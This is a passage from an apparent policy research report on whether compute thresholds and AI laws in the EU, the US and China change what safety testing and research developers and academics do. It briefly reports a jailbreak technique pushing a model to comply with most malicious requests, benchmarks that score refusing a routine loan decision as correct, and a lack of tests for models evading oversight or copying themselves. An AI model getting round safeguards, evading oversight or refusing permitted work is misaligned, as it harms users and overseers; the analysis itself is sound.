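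The effect should be greatest for risks that few others will pay to test. Software companies and their customers already buy cyber tests, and the British and American governments bought security evaluations without a statute like the AI Act. Sociotechnical tests of general-purpose models have fewer obvious buyers, so the €1.2 million lot for them may change more research than the €2 million lot for cyber offence.

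## Compute thresholds: who is tested on each side of the line

A compute threshold could serve as a natural experiment on whether legal duties change how developers test their models. But researchers can't compare models just above and just below the line without knowing how much computation was used to train each one, and most developers do not publish that.

### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust its parameters, the numbers it learns (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*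 (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP is approximately C = 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

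Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models, P in the formula counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed actually used. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, so the margin of error is wider than the gap between the two models in the example.

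The Commission's rules for counting compute also affect safety work. Developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later discard. They can leave out evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments, so more thorough testing never puts a model over the threshold.

### Modified and distilled models

A company that adapts somebody else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A company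 that adapts a systemic-risk model past this limit takes on the full evaluation duties, but the European Commission expects few adaptations to reach it at present.

Under this rule, the same additional work on a model can trigger evaluation duties for one company but not for another. If the original developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the evaluation duties begin, because all of a provider's later work counts towards the same model. If another company does that work, it uses only 22 per cent of the original compute and normally acquires no duties. The one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that company as a provider.

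Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates a trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model on it takes 1.8 × 10^23. The small model's total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, because the guidelines leave out the large model's training. The small model may still have learned much of what the large one can do.

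### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers, including Mistral AI in France, ByteDance and Huawei in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also took that much. Its list stops around mid-2025, so the number is now higher. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months.

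The first model known to exceed California's threshold of 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how quickly others would follow. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then used the historical pattern of smaller runs to estimate how many models would come close to that size.

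| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative scenario | Median | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The forecast's median is based on the assumption that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold each year. The forecast covers only notable models from new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, count as one.

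### Do developers stay below the line?

Economists use a bunching test to detect whether people are avoiding a threshold. If a tax rate rises at a certain income, some people will arrange to earn slightly less, so incomes pile up just below the threshold and thin out just above it. If developers were avoiding the AI Act's threshold, models would similarly cluster just under 10^25 FLOP, beginning after EU negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023.

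A bunching test needs accurate compute figures on both sides of the line, a good estimate of how models would be distributed without the law, and more models than there are now. Suppose 20 models took between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three would fall between 8 × 10^24 and the threshold, and about three between the threshold and 1.25 × 10^25. With six models, five or more would fall below the threshold by chance 11 per cent of the time. The result would pass the usual 5 per cent standard only if all six were below it, so the test would miss avoidance by one or two developers.

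The compute figures are also too uncertain for a bunching test. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of its 33 models. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores, and in a check on models with known compute these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the benchmark method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. If a developer stayed below the threshold by training more efficiently, its model would score unusually well for its compute, so the method would place the model above the threshold and hide the behaviour the test looks for.

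Six of the 33 models have estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers trying to avoid the threshold would probably have stayed below it, but all six models came out before the duties began in August 2025. Developers may also have chosen this level because 10^25 is a round number. In November 2023, shortly before the EU agreement, Inflection AI announced a model trained with that amount of compute. These figures therefore don't show whether developers were avoiding the threshold.

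The largest developers have little reason to avoid the threshold this way. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so xAI would have had to cut its training compute by 98 per cent to stay below the EU line. Avoidance makes more sense for a developer such as Mistral AI, whose first Mistral Large took only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Such developers can also hope that the threshold will be raised. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

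### Safety testing above and below the line

Models above the EU threshold should in theory get much more outside scrutiny. The Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where appropriate, access to a version with few safeguards, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. A developer whose models all took less than 10^25 FLOP to train normally has none of these duties. Even above 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 leaves outside evaluation optional, although Illinois has approved a bill, S.B. 315, that makes it compulsory, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

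Two capable open-weight models, both probably well below the EU threshold, received very different testing from their developers. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI still tested the model under its voluntary framework, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and concluded that even then it fell short of the framework's "High" level.

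DeepSeek's R1 started from a similar amount of training compute. Its original technical report, from January 2025, included no tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek added safety evaluations to the version published in *Nature* that September. That month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. The Center could test these models without a compute threshold because its remit already covered foreign AI.

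Testing also varies widely among developers above the line. Google DeepMind studied manipulation with more than 10,000 people, while xAI relied on a single test, a word game between two models. These few cases are not a representative sample, but in all of them the developer's priorities explain the testing better than the threshold does.

Which developers publish safety frameworks doesn't closely match the threshold either. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, six appear in METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other six, including ByteDance, Huawei and Mistral AI, do not, although Mistral AI has signed the Code, which requires a framework. METR's comparison also covers six companies with no model on Epoch AI's list, such as Cohere and G42. Publishing a framework was voluntary for most of this period, so these figures describe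 what companies did before the law could have had much effect. They suggest that any later study should compare each developer with its own earlier behaviour, not just with developers on the other side of the line.

### Research on the threshold itself

The threshold has created research on how to apply it. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports on how to classify models under the Act. One of these, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), sets out which operations should count, when a developer can know that it will cross the line, and how a regulator could check. For example, a regulator could compare compute estimates based on the chips with those based on the number of parameters, or monitor large computing clusters for undeclared training runs.

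Erben and colleagues had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had given details of its training methods or how it allocated compute. Few scientists would need to know exactly which operations count toward a total of 10^25 if the law did not use that number. The answers help determine who must test for dangers, but they provide no information about the dangers themselves.

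The law has had a milder effect on Epoch AI's counts. The organisation was collecting compute data to study trends and costs before the law set any thresholds. The law gave it specific thresholds to count models against, such as 10^25 floating-point operations, and a new audience for the results.

Other Joint Research Centre reports examine criteria that could supplement compute. One, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since some harms, such as those from bias, grow with the number of users. A threshold based on reach could bring a small but very popular chatbot under the systemic-risk duties and give its developer more reason to study discrimination. The Commission does not seem to consider this work urgent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports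 that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and lowered the priority of systemic-risk criteria.

Researchers have also studied the compute that a model uses after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^16. The longer answer may be much better, but none of this compute counts towards the training total. The law did not start this line of research, since Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI published a study of the trade-off between training compute and compute per answer in 2023, before the EU had agreed on its threshold. They found that on some tasks a developer could save roughly nine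 tenths of the training compute by using ten to a hundred times more on each answer.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and think evaluations should then determine what precautions a model needs. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, give three reasons for using compute besides the fact that developers can estimate it in advance. It correlates with capability, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it is expensive, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

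Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, published the main critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in the same year. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, better training methods and extra computation during use let small models overtake larger ones. A fixed threshold therefore soon becomes outdated, and legislators who set one overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will do. Hooker preferred thresholds that change with the field and account for other measures of risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar objection about efficient training. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on legal grounds that compute thresholds depart from the Act's original definition, which did not depend on any particular technology.

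Events since then have supported much of Hooker's argument. DeepSeek built a capable reasoning model using about a third as much compute as the EU threshold, and Erben and colleagues accept that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model is in use, but recommend using it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's median forecast is that even California's threshold would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027.

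Heim and Koessler's argument for a compute filter also has some support. The model that most alarmed the US government in 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic already had several models on Epoch AI's list, so a compute filter would have directed regulators to the right company. CSIS describes how the government instead restricted Mythos and another Anthropic model by name in June, about two months after Mythos's limited release. A regulator that waits for evidence of dangerous abilities can act only once the model exists, whereas the AI Act can require a developer to notify the Commission before training is complete.

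The two sides want the threshold for partly different purposes. Legislators must keep raising it as training runs grow if it is to pick out the most advanced models. They would have to keep lowering it to catch every model that could help with a biological attack, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute each year. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies a rising threshold. Developers might then no longer have to evaluate an older model that could still help a terrorist. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after somebody has tested it.

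The Commission has a legal duty to update the threshold when necessary, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would create a better natural experiment than the original threshold did. Developers would no longer have to evaluate a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but would still have to evaluate models above the new threshold. Researchers could then see whether developers with models between the old and new thresholds cut back their testing compared with developers still above the line. They would need only rough compute figures, but would still have very few developers to compare.

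## Counts of papers and benchmarks

Few developers train models near a compute threshold, but researchers publish thousands of AI papers every year. If a law redirects research, the number of papers and benchmarks on the risks it lists should grow faster than the number on other risks. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Both papers and benchmarks are hard to count because the totals depend on which search terms researchers use and which benchmarks they include, and because authors can adopt a law's vocabulary without changing their work.

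### Company and university papers before the Code

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

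The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) and with testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and known problems after release.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
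| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Commercial uses, including hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

In all, 67 company papers (about 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI) and 217 university papers (about 6 per cent of the universities') matched. Most of the two groups' papers on generative AI had nothing to do with safety, so these percentages don't measure how much of their safety research covered these topics.

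Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Companies have the best data on how people use their models, but publishing evidence of harm could hurt sales and help anyone suing them. They also point to the influence of people who worry mainly about existential risk and therefore study the model itself more than its everyday use. Strauss and colleagues support both explanations with examples but do not measure either cause. Still, both could explain the pattern even if the law had no effect.

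The data end more than three months before the final Code of Practice, so they work best as a baseline. They show that companies were already concentrating on pre-release testing before the Code required it. The same concentration in a later count would be weak evidence of the Code's influence.

The decline in companies' research on bias is more informative. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies were paying less attention to bias, and that academics now did nearly all the work on ethics and bias. Yet in April 2021 the Commission had proposed the AI Act, which included duties on bias in hiring and credit scoring. If companies had been preparing for those duties through published research, they should have published more on bias. The sample has an important gap, however, because these five companies mainly build general-purpose models, and the bias duties fall mostly on firms that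 make products such as hiring software.

Publications are also an incomplete record of what companies study. The number of papers appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues left out the test results in system cards. A company's paper count could therefore fall even if it did more safety research.

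The six company papers on persuasion and similar behaviour would be a useful starting point for measuring the Code's effect on manipulation research. But the original search terms did not include "manipulation", so repeating the same search would miss new papers that use the Code's term. If researchers added the word, they would also pick up old lines of work under a new name, unless they added it to the search for earlier years too.

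### Papers on the AI Act's listed uses

In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) counted papers on the uses of AI that the Act bans or classes as high-risk. In October 2024 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers that mentioned AI, either "regulation" or "governance", and words associated with one of these uses. They read the titles and abstracts, removed irrelevant papers and duplicates, and were left with 510, out of roughly 6,000 on AI regulation or governance in general.

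Education had the most papers, with 186. Worker management had 64, essential services such as credit and insurance had 52, and critical infrastructure had 28. The number of education papers rose from 37 in 2023 to 95 in the first ten months of 2024, the year the EU adopted the Act. ChatGPT is a more likely cause of this growth than the Act's legal category for education. The chatbot had become popular with students shortly before, and "chatgpt" was the second most frequent word in the abstracts of the education papers, after "student".

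The search terms also distorted some of the counts. "Regulation" matches papers on self-regulation, a term in educational psychology for how students manage their own learning. "Self-regulation" and "self-regulated learning" were among the most common keywords in the final sample, so some of the education papers probably have little to do with governing AI. Kim and colleagues found only two papers on social scoring, which the Act bans. They had searched for "social behavior" and "personal trait", so they would have missed papers that used only "social scoring" or "social credit".

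Two other findings suggest that the Act had little influence on this research up to 2024. Kim and colleagues note that the papers mentioned the Act relatively rarely. The United States and China produced the most papers, 84 and 76, compared with 20 from Germany and 18 from Italy. Researchers whose funders and partners are subject to the Act would probably respond to it most strongly, although researchers outside Europe can also respond, especially if they work with companies that sell there.

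The study cannot show whether listed uses attracted more attention than unlisted ones, because it has no separate group of unlisted uses for comparison. Its category for essential services mixes listed and unlisted uses. For example, the search term "insurance" also finds papers on motor insurance, which is not on the high-risk list.

The wording of the Act gives one reason to expect a modest effect on technical research. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. It classifies 40 as duties to set up a process, 20 as duties to produce documents, and only 27 as directly addressing a source of risk specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data or people's tendency to trust a machine too much. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management are about process. The four people who classified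 the requirements worked at the same institution and agreed least about which ones were specific to AI, so the figure of 27 is approximate.

Of those 27 requirements, 11 concern data and 8 concern human oversight. If the text of the law steers research, these subjects should attract the most research. The requirements do not explicitly mention distribution shift, in which a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training data, but a provider must still deal with it as a foreseeable risk.

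### How popular benchmarks compare with the Code

The Code is more specific about what evaluators should look for. It lists capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and propensities, which are a model's tendencies, such as discriminating or resisting changes to its goals. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well widely used benchmarks cover 13 of these capabilities and 9 of these propensities.

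The researchers reviewed the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks the companies used, and chose five of those plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers tested three language models against those labels, then used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the whole set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

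No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. The researchers also added up the questions relevant to each of the Code's four specified systemic risks. The Code doesn't match capabilities and propensities to these risks, so the researchers had to do this themselves.

| Specified systemic risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
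|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because Prandi and colleagues counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. They also counted most questions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, as tests of hallucination, because a model that doesn't know the answer may invent one. An ordinary history question can therefore count as evidence about the manipulation of voters. Likewise, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Some classifications are hard to believe. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's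 Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

The choice of benchmarks also makes the gap look larger than it was. MMLU supplies 59 per cent of the questions and BBQ, a test of social bias, another 30 per cent. Both came out years before the Code, and neither was meant to measure catastrophic risks. The researchers' own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's biological tests, but the six benchmarks do not include them. They also omit HarmBench and AgentHarm, two public collections of harmful requests from 2024. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests, and say they wanted to compare the Code with the evidence companies most commonly disclose.

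Counting questions also distorts the results. An exercise in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network might count as one question, the same as a multiple-choice question the model answers in seconds, even though the exercise can take hours and reveal far more about the danger. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments would add nothing to such a count.

The finding that no questions were about evading oversight is still useful, because a moderate rate of classification errors would not change it much. It means a company could not have met the Code's requirements with these six benchmarks alone. But all six predate the final Code, so their contents cannot show whether the Code changed what researchers built.

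### New tests and old tests under legal headings

Some researchers have used legal categories to organise their work from the start. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identifies 314 specific risks in eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read every line themselves instead of using a language model, and grouped the risks into 45 broader categories, such as automated decision-making and hate speech.

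Only part of this list comes from law. The EU documents mention 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only 7, and many of the others come from the recitals. The company policies, which restrict how customers may use a model, cover more risks than the government documents, and most of the list could be compiled without using any statute.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, turned the 314 risks into a benchmark. They first checked three existing safety benchmarks against the 45 broader categories. SALAD-Bench covered 71 per cent of them, HEx-PHI 51 per cent and HarmBench about 27 per cent. All three benchmarks drew at least partly on companies' usage policies. None of them covered automated decision-making, although all three governments' documents did.

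Zeng and colleagues then wrote tests for every risk, including the missing ones. Language models drafted requests, people edited them, and the researchers added versions that used unusual dialects or appealed to authority, for a total of 5,694 prompts. In one, a bank's AI assistant must decide whether a customer with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 a year is eligible to borrow $50,000. A model gets full marks for refusing and none for giving a decision, even with a warning attached. Across 22 models, average refusal rates ranged from 15 to 89 per cent.

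These tests are new, and the researchers wrote some of them because governments had named risks that earlier benchmarks left out. However, the loan test does not measure what the AI Act requires. The Act regulates AI that assesses creditworthiness but does not ban it. To comply, a bank would need to know whether the model treats similar men and women alike, and the bank cannot learn that from a refusal.

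The coverage figures have the same weakness as those in *Bench-2-CoP*, since both depend on the choice of benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues reported that discrimination against protected groups was missing from all three benchmarks they examined. Prandi and colleagues found more than 56,000 questions on discriminatory bias, nearly all from BBQ, which dates from 2022. Researchers were already testing language models for bias before AIR-Bench, but with benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues did not examine.

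*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) relies much more on existing tests. It translated the AI Act into technical requirements, found published benchmarks that seemed to measure each one, and ran them on 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a survey, counts about 27 benchmarks in the framework and reports that no model met all the requirements. One of these benchmarks, the BoolQ Contrast Set, contains slightly altered yes-or-no questions about short texts. It was designed to test whether models really understood what they read, and COMPL-AI uses it to assess the legal requirement of technical robustness.

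This kind of sorting can still lead to new research by exposing gaps. Less than three months after the Act entered into force, COMPL-AI concluded that existing benchmarks had serious shortcomings for judging compliance, and predicted that the Act would have "a large impact on both model and benchmark development".

Two years later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues published the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). The index grades 18 models on the Code's four risks, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The dashboard, which lists some related tests separately, shows eleven entries for harmful manipulation, five for cyber offence, three for CBRN and one for loss of control. In the loss-of-control test, models choose between set answers to questions about power, resources and survival. Other loss-of-control tests exist,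 and xAI used several under that heading in its system card for Grok 4.20, but Emmerson and colleagues included only the benchmarks that they thought gave the clearest evidence.

None of the eleven entries for manipulation measures whether a person changes their mind, and some are surprising choices. One test has a model rate political leaders and compares its ratings of democrats and autocrats. Another has it name a country's role models. The answers may reveal political bias, but the Code addresses the use of models to distort people's beliefs or behaviour. PersuSafety is a closer match, since it tells the model to persuade someone for an unethical purpose and records whether it complies.

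The index also contains new material, which Emmerson and colleagues made by rewording each item in several ways and placing it in an invented workplace with instructions, documents and earlier messages. They left the original questions out of the grades because models may have seen them in training. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only the worst result for each item. A human judge compared 96 altered items with the originals and thought that 83 per cent still tested the same harm, but only 67 per cent of the manipulation items did. Researchers may therefore need to design manipulation tests from scratch. If so, growth in the number of these tests would be a better sign of new effort than growth in tests that are easy to adapt.

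At least one benchmark has taken its content directly from European law since the Code appeared. EU-Agent-Bench (Lichkovski and colleagues, 2025), which Emmerson and colleagues cite, places AI agents in generated scenarios and marks their answers by whether they break EU legal rules.

### China's list of 31 risks

China links a legal list of risks more closely to compulsory testing. A company must undergo a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the public, as *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains, and must meet a standard called the Basic Security Requirements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the April 2025 version, which covers 31 categories of risk across content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The 2024 version also had 31, including gender discrimination and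 the promotion of ethnic hatred. It set minimum requirements for the data that companies use in red-teaming and specified how much risk was acceptable.

*JailBench* (2025), a Chinese-language benchmark, builds on the risk categories in the 2024 version of the standard. Specialists in security and linguistics helped expand these into 40 types of risk in five areas, which form the basis of its dataset. The standard therefore determined much of what the benchmark tests. It is less clear that the benchmark exists because of the standard, since developers of Chinese models would have needed safety tests in Chinese anyway.

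Company policies suggest that binding rules influence companies more than official mentions of a risk do. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two companies in its sample that served mainland China, with China's 2023 rules for generative AI. Both companies' policies covered more than 90 per cent of the categories in the rules. They were also the only policies in the sample to cover disruption of social order, which appears only in Chinese regulation, and unfair market practices, which EU and American documents also mention. No company's policy covered harm to workers' rights and job quality, which President Biden's executive order mentioned without imposing a direct duty on AI companies.

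This comparison covers only two Chinese companies at one point in time. It concerns what they forbid users to do, so it doesn't show that either company studied the listed risks more. The paper adds that some of the official categories, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. A laboratory could work extensively on such categories and do very little for safety as most researchers use the word.

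The Chinese list can also be compared with Europe's. Its 31 categories mostly concern what a model says to its users, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says the rules could be extended to cover more severe, system-level threats. If lists influence what gets researched, Chinese developers should have put relatively more effort into harmful content, and European signatories of the Code relatively more into CBRN and loss of control. Differences in politics, language and model capability could produce the same contrast, so a change within one country after it revised its list would be stronger evidence.

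Such a change may be coming for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. China's standards body has announced a mandatory national standard on their security. *Boiling the Frog*, which tests the safety of agents over several turns of interaction, was published while Chinese regulators were still developing their rules, so they could borrow from it when writing the standard.

### Comparing listed and unlisted risks over time

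None of these studies compares research on listed and unlisted risks before and after a law. The counts by Strauss and Kim and their colleagues stop before the final Code, and each benchmark study describes a collection of tests at a single point in time. The laws provide the best available pairs of listed and unlisted risks for such a comparison. For example, the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but not financial fraud detection, although banks use similar data and methods for both.

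Suppose researchers published 40 papers a year on bias in credit scoring before the Act and 70 afterwards, while papers on bias in fraud detection rose from 40 to 60. Researchers could use the increase of 20 papers in fraud detection to estimate how much credit scoring would have grown without the law. The remaining 10 papers would be the estimated effect of listing credit scoring in the Act. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that both subjects would otherwise have grown by the same number of papers, which researchers can partly check by comparing their growth in earlier years.

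The method would underestimate the law's effect if researchers used results from one subject in the other. A bank that developed a way to find bias in credit scoring could apply it to fraud detection, and papers on both would increase. The method would overestimate the effect if credit-scoring researchers began to mention the Act's categories in their abstracts without changing their research, because searches would then find more of their papers. To guard against this, the people who classify the papers could read only the descriptions of the experiments, with the legal terms removed.

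A similar study of the Code could compare tests of general-purpose models for manipulation, which is one of the four specified risks, with tests for discrimination, which is not. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists indicators that could help, including the safety benchmarks and datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face and their update histories. These dates would show whether a test predates the Code. But a public count would leave out the tests that the AI Office has commissioned for its private use, which result most directly from the law.

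## Interviews and case histories from fairness and explanation research

Interviews can at least partly explain why researchers chose their subjects, which counts of papers cannot. Older laws on discrimination and data protection also provide a much longer history to study than the AI Act does.

### Ten computer scientists on fairness research

*Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe who study how to find and reduce bias in automated decisions. The interviews took place in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The team wrote to 20 people listed in the directory of one EU-funded project on fair AI, of whom eleven agreed and ten took part. Each participant had a doctorate in computer science and led at least one research project. Four worked in Germany, two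 in the United Kingdom, and one each in Belgium, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands.

Two professors described companies that became interested in fairness because of the law. One, in Italy, said a company's interest in his techniques "was motivated by the rules, by the law". He compared this with privacy twenty years earlier, when "nobody cared about privacy issues until the regulations came out". The other, in the Netherlands, worked with an insurance company on risk models. He said the insurer didn't consider its existing models unfair, but wanted "to be prepared and even steer the discussion" in case legislation came. The insurer's wish to steer the discussion fits the opposite explanation, in which companies shape the law.

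These accounts agree with what Deng and colleagues found about companies preparing for regulation. They also show how a law can affect academics who have no duties under it. Fairness researchers need data about people. Banks and insurers have such data, as well as real decisions to study and money for joint projects, and a company that expects a legal duty has a reason to share all three. But the company also limits the work. The Italian professor could have built several credit-scoring models for a bank, such as one predicting default within six months and another within a year, but the bank could not afford to build and maintain them all.

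Several of these scientists had worked on fairness before 2015, when few computer scientists took it seriously. One recalled searching online for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analysts. The Dutch professor spent years persuading colleagues that the problem mattered. The Commission proposed the AI Act years later, so the Act did not create these scientists' interest in fairness. At most, it brought money and partners to an existing field.

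Another interviewee, a professor in Germany, called her projects on fair AI "just a funding tool". She was talking about secure jobs for researchers, not about regulation, and Fahimi and colleagues stress that the interviewees still considered the research important. But her remark suggests that if a funder adopted a new legal category, a professor with three researchers to employ might look for a way to describe their skills in the funder's terms. Some interviewees adapted projects to the staff they already had, which would favour relabelling over new research. The need to pay salaries could also push a group out of a subject once governments remove it from official remits, as Britain and the United States have done with bias.

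Research sometimes starts before it is funded, however. A professor in Britain said that researchers usually become interested in an area, write an initial paper, and then get a grant. If that is typical, funders who call for proposals are mostly choosing among ideas researchers have already tried out.

The study is weak evidence about researchers in general. Fahimi and colleagues ran it within the EU project from which they drew their list, so most interviewees were collaborators on a project that already treated fairness as important. They spoke to no companies, so their account of companies' motives is second-hand. They also did not interview anyone who had considered fairness research and chosen something else, although such people could best describe what a funder's priorities displace. They warn that people tend to tidy up their reasons in retrospect, and recommend larger surveys and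 observation inside laboratories.

The results may also not apply to people who test general-purpose models for biological or cyber risks, because they have different customers, including governments that bought such tests without any AI statute. Even for bias, company interest does not guarantee published research, since the largest AI developers were publishing less on it while the EU was negotiating the Act.

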